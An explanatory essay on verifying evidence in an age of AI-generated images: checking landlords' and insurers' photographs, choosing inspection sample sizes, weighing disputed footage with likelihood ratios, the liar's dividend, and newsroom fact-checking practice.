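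Mobile networks can estimate the size of a crowd from the number of phones connected to nearby masts. Suppose a network with 30% of the market normally has 1,800 phones in the area and has 9,000 during a rally. Dividing the extra 7,200 phones by 0.3 gives an estimate of 24,000 people. This assumes that everyone brought one phone and left it on, but protesters who fear the police may leave theirs at home. The network only needs to release totals, which matters because a list of the phones would identify the protesters.

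Anyone who estimates a crowd should publish the map, zones, densities, times and pictures with the result, and say whether the figure is a peak or a total. Then, if the police announce 15,000 and an independent team announces 24,000, readers can find out whether they disagree about the boundary, the density or the hour.

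## Checking photographs submitted as proof of compliance

Councils, insurers and government agencies accept photographs as proof of compliance because sending someone to look costs more. Thousands of people recorded the Detroit rally on their phones, but usually only one person photographs a smoke alarm on a bedroom ceiling, and that person may be the landlord, who faces a fine if the alarm is missing.

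A landlord in Leeds, England, used an AI-generated picture of a smoke detector to claim that illegally sublet properties had detectors. Council inspectors discovered the deception and found serious breaches of fire safety, and a court convicted and fined him. This account comes from *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants*, a software-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The entry doesn't give the amount of the fine or explain how the inspectors discovered the deception. It is fair evidence that a landlord has tried this, but little help in detecting similar cases.

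Letting agents made false claims about smoke alarms before image generators existed. London Property Licensing's *Failure to fit smoke alarms costs Walthamstow lettings agent £10,000* describes an agency whose licence application stated that a house had three smoke alarms. Officers visited in February 2018 and found none. The agency said the tenants had removed them, but the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had ever fitted any. A photograph used to be better evidence than a statement on a form, because the sender needed a real alarm to photograph. Now that anyone can add an alarm to a picture of a ceiling, a photograph without supporting evidence is only slightly better than the statement.

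Most ways of checking viral footage fail on a landlord's photograph of an alarm he says he fitted. No seismometer or news agency recorded the fitting, a white ceiling has no landmarks to match with a map, and a reverse image search won't find an older copy of a newly generated picture. Detectors also struggle with small edits. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tests edits inside real photographs, with about half of the edits covering less than 5% of the picture, and argues that detectors depend on traces spread across the whole image. A landlord could paste only the generated alarm into his original photograph, leaving no such traces in the rest of the picture.

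The reviewer may also have thousands of files to check, each of which looks ordinary on its own. A man in London bought insurance policies under invented names and claimed on them 45 times, always for an accidentally damaged television. According to the City of London Police, insurers paid 26 of the claims, at an average of about £1,200. Someone who compared the claims might have noticed the pattern, so it is worth searching for each new photograph in earlier submissions as well as on the internet.

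The reviewer has two advantages over a newsroom. The alarm should still be on the ceiling, so somebody can go and look at it. Before anyone takes the picture, the reviewer can also decide what evidence to ask for.

### Damage, building work and public contracts

An insurance claimant can use AI to exaggerate the damage from a real accident. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm briefing, includes photographs of minor damage to a car and minor water damage, each beside a version that AI has made look worse. Checking that a car accident happened would not expose this kind of fraud, because the car, the owner and the accident are all real and only the extent of the damage is false.

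Online shoppers use the same trick to get refunds without returning the goods. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), merchants and platform workers describe buyers who edited photographs to add cracks to the edges of shoes and mould to durians, or to turn red goods pink so that they could say the product was not as described. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a press report that platforms and service centres couldn't tell whether such pictures were AI-generated.

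Older methods also still work. One British claimant submitted photographs of a damaged Range Rover, altered bank statements, and a forged Los Angeles police report. Investigators found that the photographs came from elsewhere. Insurance Business' *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer* reports that he blamed deepfakes, a small-scale example of the liar's dividend. He pleaded guilty to fraud in March 2025, and the court ordered him to repay £59,987. The police report was probably the easiest item to check, since an insurer could have asked the Los Angeles police whether they had issued it.

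In construction, the false evidence may be an invoice. FIA's *Landlord fined after trying to trick safety investigators* (2016) describes a High Wycombe landlord whom the council had told to fireproof a five-bedroom house and install a fire door. She said the work was complete, but a follow-up visit found it only partly done. She then gave the council a builder's invoice that she and an accomplice had faked to show that she had ordered the work.

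The follow-up visit worked because an inspector can see that a fire door is missing. But plaster or concrete later covers much building work, and a photograph taken beforehand may be the only record of it. If a builder fakes that photograph, an inspector who visits a year later will see only the finished wall. To check the work, the inspector has to either visit before the builder covers it or cut holes in a sample of walls.

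Agencies that pay for public works also depend on contractors' own records. The best-documented recent dispute involves financial statements rather than photographs. Venergy, a construction management company, claimed about $4.23 million from the US Department of Veterans Affairs for contract delays. The department's damages expert couldn't reconcile the company's audited financial statements with information received earlier, and the department alleged that someone had placed white boxes over parts of the statements for three years. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* reports that the appeals board dismissed the claim as a sanction after finding that the alterations could have inflated it by more than $1.1 million.

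Nobody has established that AI was involved. The chief executive testified that a former employee with access to his Adobe account was a proponent of Grok, an AI tool, but he didn't know whether that person had altered anything. The department caught the alterations by comparing the documents with earlier figures, a check that works whatever tool the forger used. An agency that keeps its own dated pictures of a road before repairs can check a contractor's photographs against them in the same way.

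### What each control stops

Debevoise recommends several controls to insurers, and most would also suit a council or a contracting agency. Another control worth including is controlled capture, which means the sender must take the picture inside an app that records and signs it immediately.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Pictures from the internet, careless edits | False metadata, staged scenes | Little money, but honest senders may no longer have the file |
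| Several angles with a reference object | Edits to a single picture, exaggerated size | A set of matching fakes, staged scenes | A few minutes for the sender, more for the reviewer |
| Controlled capture | Uploads of pictures made earlier | A picture of a screen, staged scenes | Building the app, and excluding people without a suitable phone |
| Live video directed by the inspector | Most prepared images | Staged scenes, possibly at another address | Staff time and an appointment |
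| Unannounced visit | Almost any false claim about something still visible | Work inside walls, changes after the visit | Travel, staff and a legal right to enter |

Asking for the original file is the easiest check and a sensible default. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) suggests that insurers require time-stamped photographs with plenty of metadata. But an honest person who sent the picture through a messaging app and then changed phones may no longer have the metadata. The sender's phone can hold more evidence than the file. A landscaper in Singapore used Google's Gemini to fabricate a photograph of a crocodile at a reservoir, and the authorities searched for the animal and suspended water activities. According to IBTimes UK's *Landscaper Used Gemini AI Twice to Fool Boss With Fake Crocodile Photo* (2026), phone screenshots exposed him, and he received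 five weeks in prison. Insurers usually can't search a claimant's phone, though, and have to leave that to the police.

A reference object gives the reviewer a scale. If a claimant holds a bank card (8.6 centimetres long) against the bumper and the dent is twice as long as the card, the dent is about 17 centimetres across. A second photograph from the side should give about the same length. Someone using an AI tool to enlarge the dent has to do so consistently in every photograph, which is harder than altering one, though image generators will probably get better at it.

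With live video, the sender doesn't know what the inspector will ask for. An officer checking a smoke alarm could have the landlord start outside at the door number, walk to the bedroom without interrupting the video, press the test button, and turn the alarm over to show the date on the back. The officer can also hear whether the alarm sounds, which a photograph can't show. Stevenage Borough Council's *Smoke and Carbon Monoxide* explains that English landlords need an alarm on every storey, in working order at the start of each new tenancy. An authentic photograph of an alarm therefore proves only part of what the law requires.

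A visit is the strongest control, especially when someone claims that something is gone, because no photograph can prove a theft. When the City of London Police searched the home of a man who had reported a large Lego collection stolen, they found matching sets on display in the living room and copies of fake invoices on his computer. A search like that needs a warrant, and even a routine inspection needs a legal right to enter and sometimes notice to the occupier. Notice gives a landlord time to put up an alarm, which is still good for the tenant, but the council would then never learn that the earlier photograph was false.

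Tenants can often check whether the alarm in a landlord's photograph works, since they live with it and have a reason to want it working. A council could send them a short message asking them to press the test button and reply, and treat an answer that contradicts the landlord's as grounds for a visit. In Hillingdon, in west London, a tenant complained in November 2024 about damp and faulty electrics. BOP Property's *Rogue landlords with fraud convictions sentenced over HMO breach*, an estate agent's account, says that officers then arrived unannounced and found that the mains-wired smoke detectors were missing. Some tenants won't answer honestly because they fear eviction, so silence or a "yes" shouldn't rule out a visit.

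### How controlled capture can record a false scene

With controlled capture, the council sends the landlord a link to an app that opens the phone's camera and refuses files from the photo gallery. When he takes the picture, the app signs it and uploads it immediately. The council's server records when the picture arrives, so the landlord can't backdate it by changing his phone's clock. If he has already generated a fake image of an alarm, he can't submit that file unless he tampers with the app or misuses its key, which are also risks with other signed credentials.

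He can instead display the generated picture on a good monitor and photograph the monitor. The app will sign that photograph, and every check on the signature will succeed. Sometimes a screen can be recognised by reflections or by moiré, a ripple pattern that appears when the screen's pixels don't line up with the camera's, but a careful forger can reduce both. It is better to have the app record a few seconds of video while the sender moves the phone sideways. In a real room, a nearby lamp shifts across the picture more than the wall behind it does, whereas on a flat screen showing a still image, the two shift together. Some phones can also measure distance directly and would detect that the "room" is flat.

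None of this helps when the scene is real but arranged for the camera. A landlord can tape an alarm without a battery to the ceiling and take it down afterwards, or photograph the same alarm in ten flats. The phone's location won't reliably show which flat he is in, because satellite positioning indoors may be too imprecise to distinguish a flat from the one above it. A continuous recording that starts at the front door is better, and so is a list of the alarms' serial numbers, which would show that the same alarm was used in all ten flats.

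Motor insurers have dealt with staged evidence for years. Insurance Times (2022) reports the sentencing of a man who had bought damaged vehicles from salvage dealers and used them to claim for damage and theft. Photographs of those cars would have passed every test of authenticity because the damage was real. In another case, two men deliberately crashed two cars into each other, including an Aston Martin whose value they had overstated. The City of London Police's *Man jailed for £100,000 ‘crash for cash’ plot* (2024) attributes the discovery to inconsistencies between the men's accounts of the collision and the damage to the cars. A signing camera would have made this claim look stronger. Insurers can check for such inconsistencies by questioning each driver separately and comparing their answers with the damage.

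The sender usually controls the record. In November 2026 a property maintenance company launched Room by Room, a free phone tool that lets landlords and letting agents produce dated damp and mould reports with photographs. *Free damp and mould recording tool launched for landlords* (Loc, 2026) describes it as a way to create a record of a home's condition. Such a record could protect an honest landlord whose tenants really had removed the alarms. It would be more convincing if the tenant received a copy the same day and had a chance to object.

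### How many sites to visit

A council that accepts photographs from 10,000 homes can't visit them all, but it can visit a random sample. Suppose 5% of the photographs are false. The chance that a single random visit finds nothing wrong is 95%, or 0.95. The chance that two visits both find nothing wrong is 0.95 × 0.95, and for n visits it is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.95^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, the council needs this number to be no more than 0.05:

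n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

So it takes 59 visits. If only 1% of the photographs are false, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 298.1, or 299 visits. Dividing three by the false share gives approximately the same results, 60 and 300.

The total number of homes hardly matters when it is large, so 59 visits would be enough for 100,000 homes as well as for 10,000. A small batch needs somewhat fewer. If a housing company submits 200 photographs and ten are false, 51 visits are enough, because each photograph the inspector confirms raises the proportion of false ones among the rest.

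These figures assume the inspector always recognises a false report. If she misses one in five, for example because the landlord has hung up a dead alarm, the council has to treat a 5% share of false reports as 4%, and it needs 74 visits. The sample also has to stay random. If the inspector goes next door when nobody answers, the sample will tend to leave out landlords who avoid inspections. The council should return to the addresses where nobody answered, and count any it never gets into as unverified.

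The sample would also miss most of the false reports. At 5%, 500 of the 10,000 reports would be false, and 59 visits would turn up about three. If inspectors find an alarm on all 59 visits, the council can be fairly confident that the false share is below 5%, but 400 homes might still lack alarms. A sample shows whether the photographs are trustworthy as a group, so a bad result is a reason to visit many more homes. Inspectors should make extra visits where a tenant has complained or two photographs look alike, but leave those visits out of the estimate.

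A sample large enough to detect cheating may be far too small to deter it. *Councils gain new £7k fine powers to tackle rogue landlords* (Eichler, 2026) reports that English councils have been able to fine private landlords up to £7,000 for serious hazards since June 2026. However, *Councils collect only 25% of fines issued to landlords* (Loc, 2026) reports that councils had collected only £7.5 million of the almost £30 million in fines they issued to landlords over two financial years. With 59 visits among 10,000 homes, a landlord's chance of a visit is about 0.6%. Multiplying that by £7,000 and by one quarter gives an expected penalty of about £10. If fitting proper alarms costs £100 (an invented figure), faking the photograph is still profitable until the council visits about 570 homes. A conviction for fraud would add to the deterrent, but prosecution is expensive. *Landlord pays price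 for mismanagement of Leeds rental property* (Leeds City Council, 2025) reports a £537 fine and £6,542 in council legal costs in a different Leeds case, which involved damp and fire hazards. The court ordered the landlord to pay both.

### When honest people are refused

Stricter checks also flag people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with photographs, 200 of which include a fake, and its detector performs as well as Hive AI did on SynCred-Bench, catching 75.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 0.9% of the real images. It would flag about 150 fakes and 88 honest claims, so 37% of the flagged claims would be honest. If only 20 claims included a fake, the detector would flag 15 of them and about 90 honest ones.

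Denying every flagged claim would therefore harm many honest customers. An insurer could instead make a video call for each flagged claim. In the first example that would mean 238 calls, a modest amount of work for 10,000 claims. Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting in ways that deny legitimate claims or greatly delay them. Delay matters a good deal to a family with a flooded kitchen, and they may have thrown out the ruined carpet before the insurer asks for a second photograph.

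Proving that a photo is fake doesn't settle what the insurer owes, because the claimant may still have real damage. Many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, so a claimant who exaggerates a dent could lose the whole payment. According to Debevoise, insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse the inflated part when the proof of fraud isn't definitive, and may deny the whole claim when the signs of fraud are strong. This compromise is reasonable, although it leaves a forger caught on weak evidence no worse off than an honest claimant.

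Who pays for a mistake depends on the scheme. When an insurer pays a false claim, other customers eventually share the cost through higher premiums. In the Chinese refund disputes, the merchants bear the cost. One merchant said that buyers threatened to post the false pictures in bad reviews, and that such reviews could lower a shop's rating even when they carried an "AI-generated" tag. The platform sets the rules for evidence but loses much less than the merchant when those rules fail, so it has less reason to pay for better checks.

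If a council wrongly accepts a photograph of a smoke alarm, the tenant is in danger, whereas wrongly doubting one means an unnecessary visit to an honest landlord. The council should therefore send an officer readily, but be slow to accuse anyone of fraud. If the officer finds an alarm missing, the council can order the landlord to fit one, and has to do the work itself if the landlord ignores the order.

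## Weighing the evidence when footage is disputed

An editor with a disputed video of a speech or a riot usually can't check the event in person and has to decide from the evidence available so far, such as a detector's score, a second video and a denial. The editor can use likelihood ratios to combine these findings without giving any of them too much weight.

### What a detector's flag is worth

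Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 50 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones, so it produces 45 correct flags and 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones because most of the clips are genuine.

The base rate is the share of clips that are synthetic before anyone runs a test. If half of 1,000 clips were synthetic, a detector that flags 90% of synthetic clips and 10% of real ones would produce 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be right.

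A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a finding separately from the base rate. It is the probability of the finding if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the claim that a clip is synthetic, the detector's flag has a ratio of 90% divided by 10%, or 9. The investigator writes the base rate as odds, here 50 synthetic clips to 950 genuine ones, or 1 to 19, and multiplies by 9. The new odds are 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9 out of 28, or 32% again. The investigator then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each further finding.

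### Adding a second angle and a repost

Suppose a clip seems as likely to be genuine as synthetic, and the newsroom's detector classifies it as real. The detector is right 54.7% of the time on genuine and synthetic clips alike, which is close to the balanced accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Seedance 2.0 clips in RA-Bench. The odds that the clip is genuine are then 54.7% divided by 45.3%, or 1.21 to 1.

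A reporter then finds a second video that shows the same scene from another position. Suppose a matching second view turns up for 60% of genuine clips from busy places but only 6% of fakes. A match is therefore 10 times as likely for a genuine clip from a busy place as for a fake. Finally, someone finds the original clip on another account.

| Finding | Ratio | Odds that the clip is genuine | Probability |
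|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Weak detector's "real" verdict | 1.21 | 1.21 to 1 | 55% |
| Matching second angle | 10 | 12.1 to 1 | 92% |
| Repost of the same clip | 1 | 12.1 to 1 | 92% |

The repost adds no evidence because people share fakes as readily as genuine clips. Nearly all the useful evidence came from the second angle, so an hour spent looking for footage from other cameras helped far more than running the detector.

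Failing to find a second view of an event is also evidence. On the same figures, no second view turns up for 40% of genuine clips and 94% of fakes, a ratio of 0.43. If a clip had even odds of being genuine before the search, that result would lower the probability to about 30%. On an empty road at night, hardly any genuine clip would have a second view, so not finding one would mean very little.

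### Findings that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent of each other once the truth is known. Two detectors often fail this condition because their training data is similar, so the same blurred, recompressed clip can mislead both.

Suppose two detectors are each 9 times as likely to flag a synthetic clip as a genuine one. If they were independent, they would be 81 times as likely to both flag a synthetic clip as a genuine one, and a flagged clip that started at odds of 1 to 19 would have an 81% chance of being synthetic. But suppose the second detector also flags 60% of the genuine clips that the first wrongly flags, and 95% of the fakes that the first catches. The second flag then has a ratio of only 95% divided by 60%, or about 1.6. The combined ratio is about 14, and the chance that the clip is synthetic is 43%. An editor who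 assumed the detectors were independent would call the clip fake when it is more likely to be genuine.

Human sources can also depend on each other. Five news sites that cite one post count as one source, and a witness who has watched the viral clip may remember the clip instead of the event. For each new finding, the investigator should ask how likely it would be if the earlier findings were wrong.

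### Ratios that nobody has measured

The ratio of 10 is a guess, because nobody has measured how often a matching second angle turns up for genuine and fake clips, whereas researchers can measure a detector's error rates. If the true ratio were 3, the probability in the table would be 78% instead of 92%, and if it were 30, 97%. The investigator should try several values and report the range. If the decision would be the same at both ends of the range, the exact ratio matters little, but if it would change, the ratio needs more work.

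A likelihood ratio also has a maximum, set by how often forgers can produce the same evidence. If they supply a matching second view for one fake in a hundred, a second view can't have a ratio above 100, however well it matches. If better generators let them do this for one fake in five, the maximum drops to five.

The starting odds may be a guess as well, and an investigator who distrusts a government can easily choose odds that lead to the answer she expected. She should write them down before looking at the evidence. It is better to publish the reasoning and a rough range than a precise figure such as 92.4%, which readers could mistake for a measurement.

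### What a denial is worth

The same calculation applies to a denial. Suppose politicians deny 95% of the fakes that embarrass them, but also 80% of the genuine recordings that do. A denial then favours "fake" by a ratio of about 1.2, which makes it as weak as the detector's verdict in the table. It would be strong evidence only if politicians rarely denied genuine footage.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses Bayes' rule to define the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips and the weak detector, about 520 genuine clips and 23 synthetic ones pass, so a politician who calls a genuine clip fake can cite a 4% chance that a clip that passes is synthetic. If 90% of the genuine clips carry signed Content Credentials and none of the fakes do, only 52 unsigned genuine clips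 pass, along with the same 23 fakes, and the chance that an unsigned clip that passes is synthetic rises to 30%.

The book concludes that liars would gain nothing by dismissing signed recordings as fake, but would gain more than before by dismissing unsigned ones, which it calls a price on not signing. This would mostly affect bystanders with ordinary phones. The conclusion about signed recordings also assumes that nobody misuses a signing key, but someone did with the Nikon camera.

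### Experiments with politicians who deny true scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested how voters respond to false denials in five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. The experiments used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Each participant either watched a video of the remarks or read a transcript.

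In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a rebuttal that the researchers had written. It claimed that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

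The false claims increased support for the politician when the evidence was text. Across the experiments, the version about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the version about opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a rebuttal. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

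In three of four tests, denying a video did not increase support. The exception was in November 2022, when Schiff and colleagues repeated their first experiment exactly with new participants, and this time blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, and the midterm elections had just taken place, but the researchers couldn't tell whether either explained the change. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody faked it, while denying a text story does not.

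It is less clear whether the rebuttals worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, belief that the politician had really made the remarks fell from 44% to about 36%, but the earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change compared with silence. In one experiment, claiming misinformation raised support more than apologizing did, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

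A later experiment did find an effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. The researchers told them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.4, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology. For the other politician, the ratings were 4.1 and 3.0.

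This result is compatible with the American one because Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw a politician stay silent. A politician who apologises for being drunk has confirmed the story, so the apology may have lowered the ratings as much as the lie raised them. People who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The sample was small, and the politicians were strangers to the participants and spoke a foreign language. Neither team found that the false claims directly affected trust in the media, except that Schiff and colleagues found lower trust after a denial than after an apology.

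People may be less likely to believe a false claim that a recording is fake when they encounter it outside the laboratory. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said a recording of him and two others was AI-generated, although investigations showed it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared public reactions to his tweet with reactions to a tweet involving a real deepfake. People trusted Ardol's tweet less, and relatively few seem to have believed him. This is one case, and the people who react to a politician's tweet aren't a random sample of the public.

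A newsroom can also respond to a false denial. The American researchers found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

### The candidate in Ghana

A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana made controversial promises in a speech, then called a video of it a deepfake. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that the video showed a real event, with several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter. The AI tools of the time could hardly have faked all of that.

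An investigator still has to ask whether each finding is evidence about the promises, since someone could film a real speech and alter only the words. If a forger replaced a sentence in one video and adjusted the lips, the crowd and the stage would still look right from every camera angle. Matching pictures are therefore strong evidence that the candidate spoke, but weak evidence of what he said. Two recordings with their own sound, made by people who don't work together, would be much better. Someone who knows the sign language could also compare the interpreter's signing with the speech, because a forger who changed the words would have to change the signing too.

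Suppose the second soundtrack has a ratio of 10 and the signing a ratio of 5. If we start from even odds and include the weak detector's ratio of 1.21, the odds that the candidate made the promises are about 60 to 1, or 98%. His denial, with a ratio of about 1.2 the other way, lowers the odds to about 50 to 1, which is still 98%. Halving the two guessed ratios would lower the probability to about 93%. If the candidate was telling the truth, the crowd could also have helped him, because he could have named people who heard him say something else.

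### President Macron and the October riots

On 17 October 2026, protests in France over living costs and education turned into riots and looting. President Trump claimed without evidence that Muslim migrants were responsible. Four days later, in Qatar, President Emmanuel Macron complained of "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that he didn't specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

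One fake image of the Paris riots appeared to show an elderly couple whom rioters had robbed and stripped to their underwear. Summers reports in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that it contained a SynthID watermark. A video with more than six million views on X appeared to show migrants hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower. Lee and Summers report in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that Meta's identification tool detected AI signatures in the video, that a pole at the top of the tower didn't match authentic photographs, and that the people were too large.

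Macron's general statement was therefore true, but it wasn't evidence about any particular clip. He would have made it whether or not a given video of a burning car was genuine, so its likelihood ratio for that video is 1. A viewer might still use the statement to dismiss the video, and Macron had an interest in making the riots look smaller. That interest doesn't show that he meant to discredit genuine footage, and nobody has identified a real clip that he called fake.

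His statement also left out misleading footage that wasn't synthetic. Lee and Summers found that a genuine video of people looting a sports shop came from Los Angeles in 2023. Another video, supposedly of looted goods on sale in the street, showed vendors in Madrid and had appeared online five days before the riots. Telling people to look out for AI would not help them with either video. Even perfect checks on the images wouldn't settle who the rioters were, which was what Macron and Trump were arguing about. That would take evidence such as arrest and court records.

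### What an accuser should have to show

*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, a newsletter commentary (Popular AI, 2026), proposes that officials who claim footage is fake should name the clip, give a method others can repeat, and correct the claim if it is wrong. This is a fair minimum for a president, who has a staff and can ask the police what happened.

Trump's accusation about the Harris rally in Detroit partly met this standard. He named a photograph and gave a reason, so others could show that he was wrong. Macron's statement contained nothing anyone could test. A vague accusation is safer for the accuser, so reporters should give it no weight if the accuser refuses to name the clip.

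Someone who claims that a video is fake should also produce any evidence that only they are likely to have. A candidate's campaign usually records his speeches, and a police force may have footage from body cameras. If the candidate says that a video is a deepfake but won't release his own recording, that counts against his claim. It counts for less if he might have withheld the recording anyway, for example because it also shows a private conversation.

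The standard of proof should be lower for people with less power. A teenager who appears in a sexual deepfake may have no other recording and no money for an expert. She should be able to get the video taken down quickly by saying it is fake, since little is lost if a platform hides it while someone checks. But her word alone shouldn't be enough to convict the classmate she suspects of making it. Courts already set different burdens of proof for different decisions, and platforms and newsrooms can do the same.

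### How newsrooms and expert teams decide

Newsrooms have long had rules for deciding when evidence is good enough. Schellmann and colleagues list style guides, the two-source rule, legal review and corrections. Under the two-source rule, reporters must find a second source before they publish a claim. If the sources are independent, this helps for the same reason as a second camera angle. But on breaking stories, reporters often check their own work. Dedicated fact-checkers are often junior or freelance, and editors can easily overrule them.

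A small newsroom that needs forensic help can ask the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the WITNESS service that examined the Ghana and Evin videos. Its teams of outside experts run their own tools on the file and also examine it themselves. WITNESS then rewrites their findings in plain language, including anything that made the results less reliable. In one case that anlen and Wojciak describe, a team's detector gave a false positive on a recording of Ghana's president, and the human experts noticed the mistake.

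The service also reports when it has no answer. Poor recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela led to inconclusive results, and some experts decline to analyse files of very low quality. An inconclusive result is frustrating for a reporter on deadline, but it doesn't change the estimate of whether the footage is real, while a confident guess could shift that estimate in the wrong direction. anlen recounts that when tools disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, the teams tracked related accounts and looked for images in a similar style.

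Fact-checkers have to choose words that fit the evidence. In *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026), Full Fact concluded that AI had made the image but assessed the event separately: "There are no official reports confirming such an attack." Lead Stories called the robbery an "unconfirmed incident" in *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026). Both left open the possibility that rioters had robbed a real couple and somebody had made the image to illustrate the story.

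Wording can also reflect doubt about the method of forgery. When a false recording of Macron circulated, Full Fact said it couldn't determine whether the voice was made with AI, edited in another way, or spoken by an impersonator. It still listed reasons to think the recording wasn't genuine, such as a short clip that repeated and then ran backwards. If Full Fact had declared the voice AI-made and an impersonator had later come forward, the mistake would have cast doubt on its correct conclusion that the recording was fake.

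"No evidence" is hard to interpret because it may mean that someone searched thoroughly or nobody looked. Claims spread in October that people had carried AK-47 rifles in the French protests. Bayo Pérez and Hernaiz (2026), writing for the verification desk of Spain's public broadcaster, reported in *No hay pruebas de que hubiera individuos con fusiles de asalto AK-47* that there was no proof and that the French authorities denied the claim. The denial makes the verdict more informative, although those authorities had an interest in the answer.

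Readers can judge such verdicts better if they can see how the newsroom reached them. Schellmann and colleagues urge newsrooms with specialist teams to publish their methods step by step and to say what they count as a reliable source, partly so that poorer newsrooms can copy the methods. When President Trump posted the photograph of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, the New York Times explained to readers how it had assessed it. According to Poynter (2026), the newspaper had found AI detectors of little help. Publishing a method also makes a correction more useful, because the newsroom can say which step failed. News outlets merely removed the fake Evin video, which doesn't inform the people who have already watched it.

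### Publishing a fake or withholding the truth

An editor who has estimated the odds that a video is genuine still has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing a fake may harm the people in it and mislead readers, while withholding a genuine video may let a false official account stand. She should publish when the odds that the video is genuine are higher than the harm of publishing a fake divided by the harm of withholding a genuine one.

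At odds of 12 to 1 that the video is real, she should publish unless publishing a fake would do more than 12 times as much harm as withholding a real video. A video that appears to show a named shopkeeper committing a murder might well fail this test, since a false accusation could get him killed and the police can investigate without publicity. A video of soldiers firing on protesters, which the government denies, might pass it easily. The same evidence can justify one action but not another. Network Rail was right to stop trains over a photograph that was probably fake, but a newspaper would have been wrong to report that the bridge had collapsed based on that photograph.

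In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes an experiment in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake. Fact-checks didn't fully restore that support. Editors therefore can't rely on a later correction to fully undo the harm of publishing a fake.

Withholding footage has drawbacks too, as the weeks of official denials after the Lekki shooting show. A genuine clip may also look fake if no established outlet will publish it, since fact-checkers sometimes cite a lack of news coverage as a sign of fakery.

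An editor with a disputed clip often has better choices than publishing it or ignoring it. If witnesses and hospitals have confirmed the event, she can report it without the video. She can also describe the video and say what remains uncertain, or wait an hour for footage from another angle if nobody is in danger meanwhile. Showing the clip labeled "unverified" is riskier, because viewers may remember the pictures and forget the label.

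Newsrooms are probably too cautious about some footage without knowing it. A published fake brings complaints and a correction, but usually no one counts it as a mistake when an editor rejects a genuine video. An editor could keep a list of the clips she rejects, with her reasons and how likely she thought each was to be genuine, then check after six months which were. If a third of the clips she had put at 10% were genuine, she would know to raise her estimates. The list would also give her some measured ratios to replace the invented ones.

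## Verifying reports of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly helped to cause harm, or nearly did, such as a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist. Two large public collections gather reports of these incidents. Human editors write up each event for the AI Incident Database, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software. Both depend heavily on news coverage, so either could include a fake video that fools a newsroom or miss a genuine one that newsrooms reject.

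### Fakes that are incidents and fakes that only show them

In April 2026, a purportedly AI-generated image reportedly misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. The AI Incident Database lists this case and another in which someone used a ChatGPT picture of a nonexistent "homeless man" in false crime reports in Florida. In such cases the fake is itself the incident, because the harm comes from people believing it. The picture of a smoke detector in Leeds is another example.

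Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes AI-made videos from September 2026 in which a runaway medical robot, a white humanoid in a blue hospital gown, sprints through a city with police in pursuit. Many have text overlays like those of a live news broadcast. One caption read, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." Some contain lettering errors that show they are synthetic, such as a shop called "Policeice" and the word "ARECN" painted on a road with its R upside down. Lead Stories suspects that some makers started from footage of human athletes, which would explain the robots' agility.

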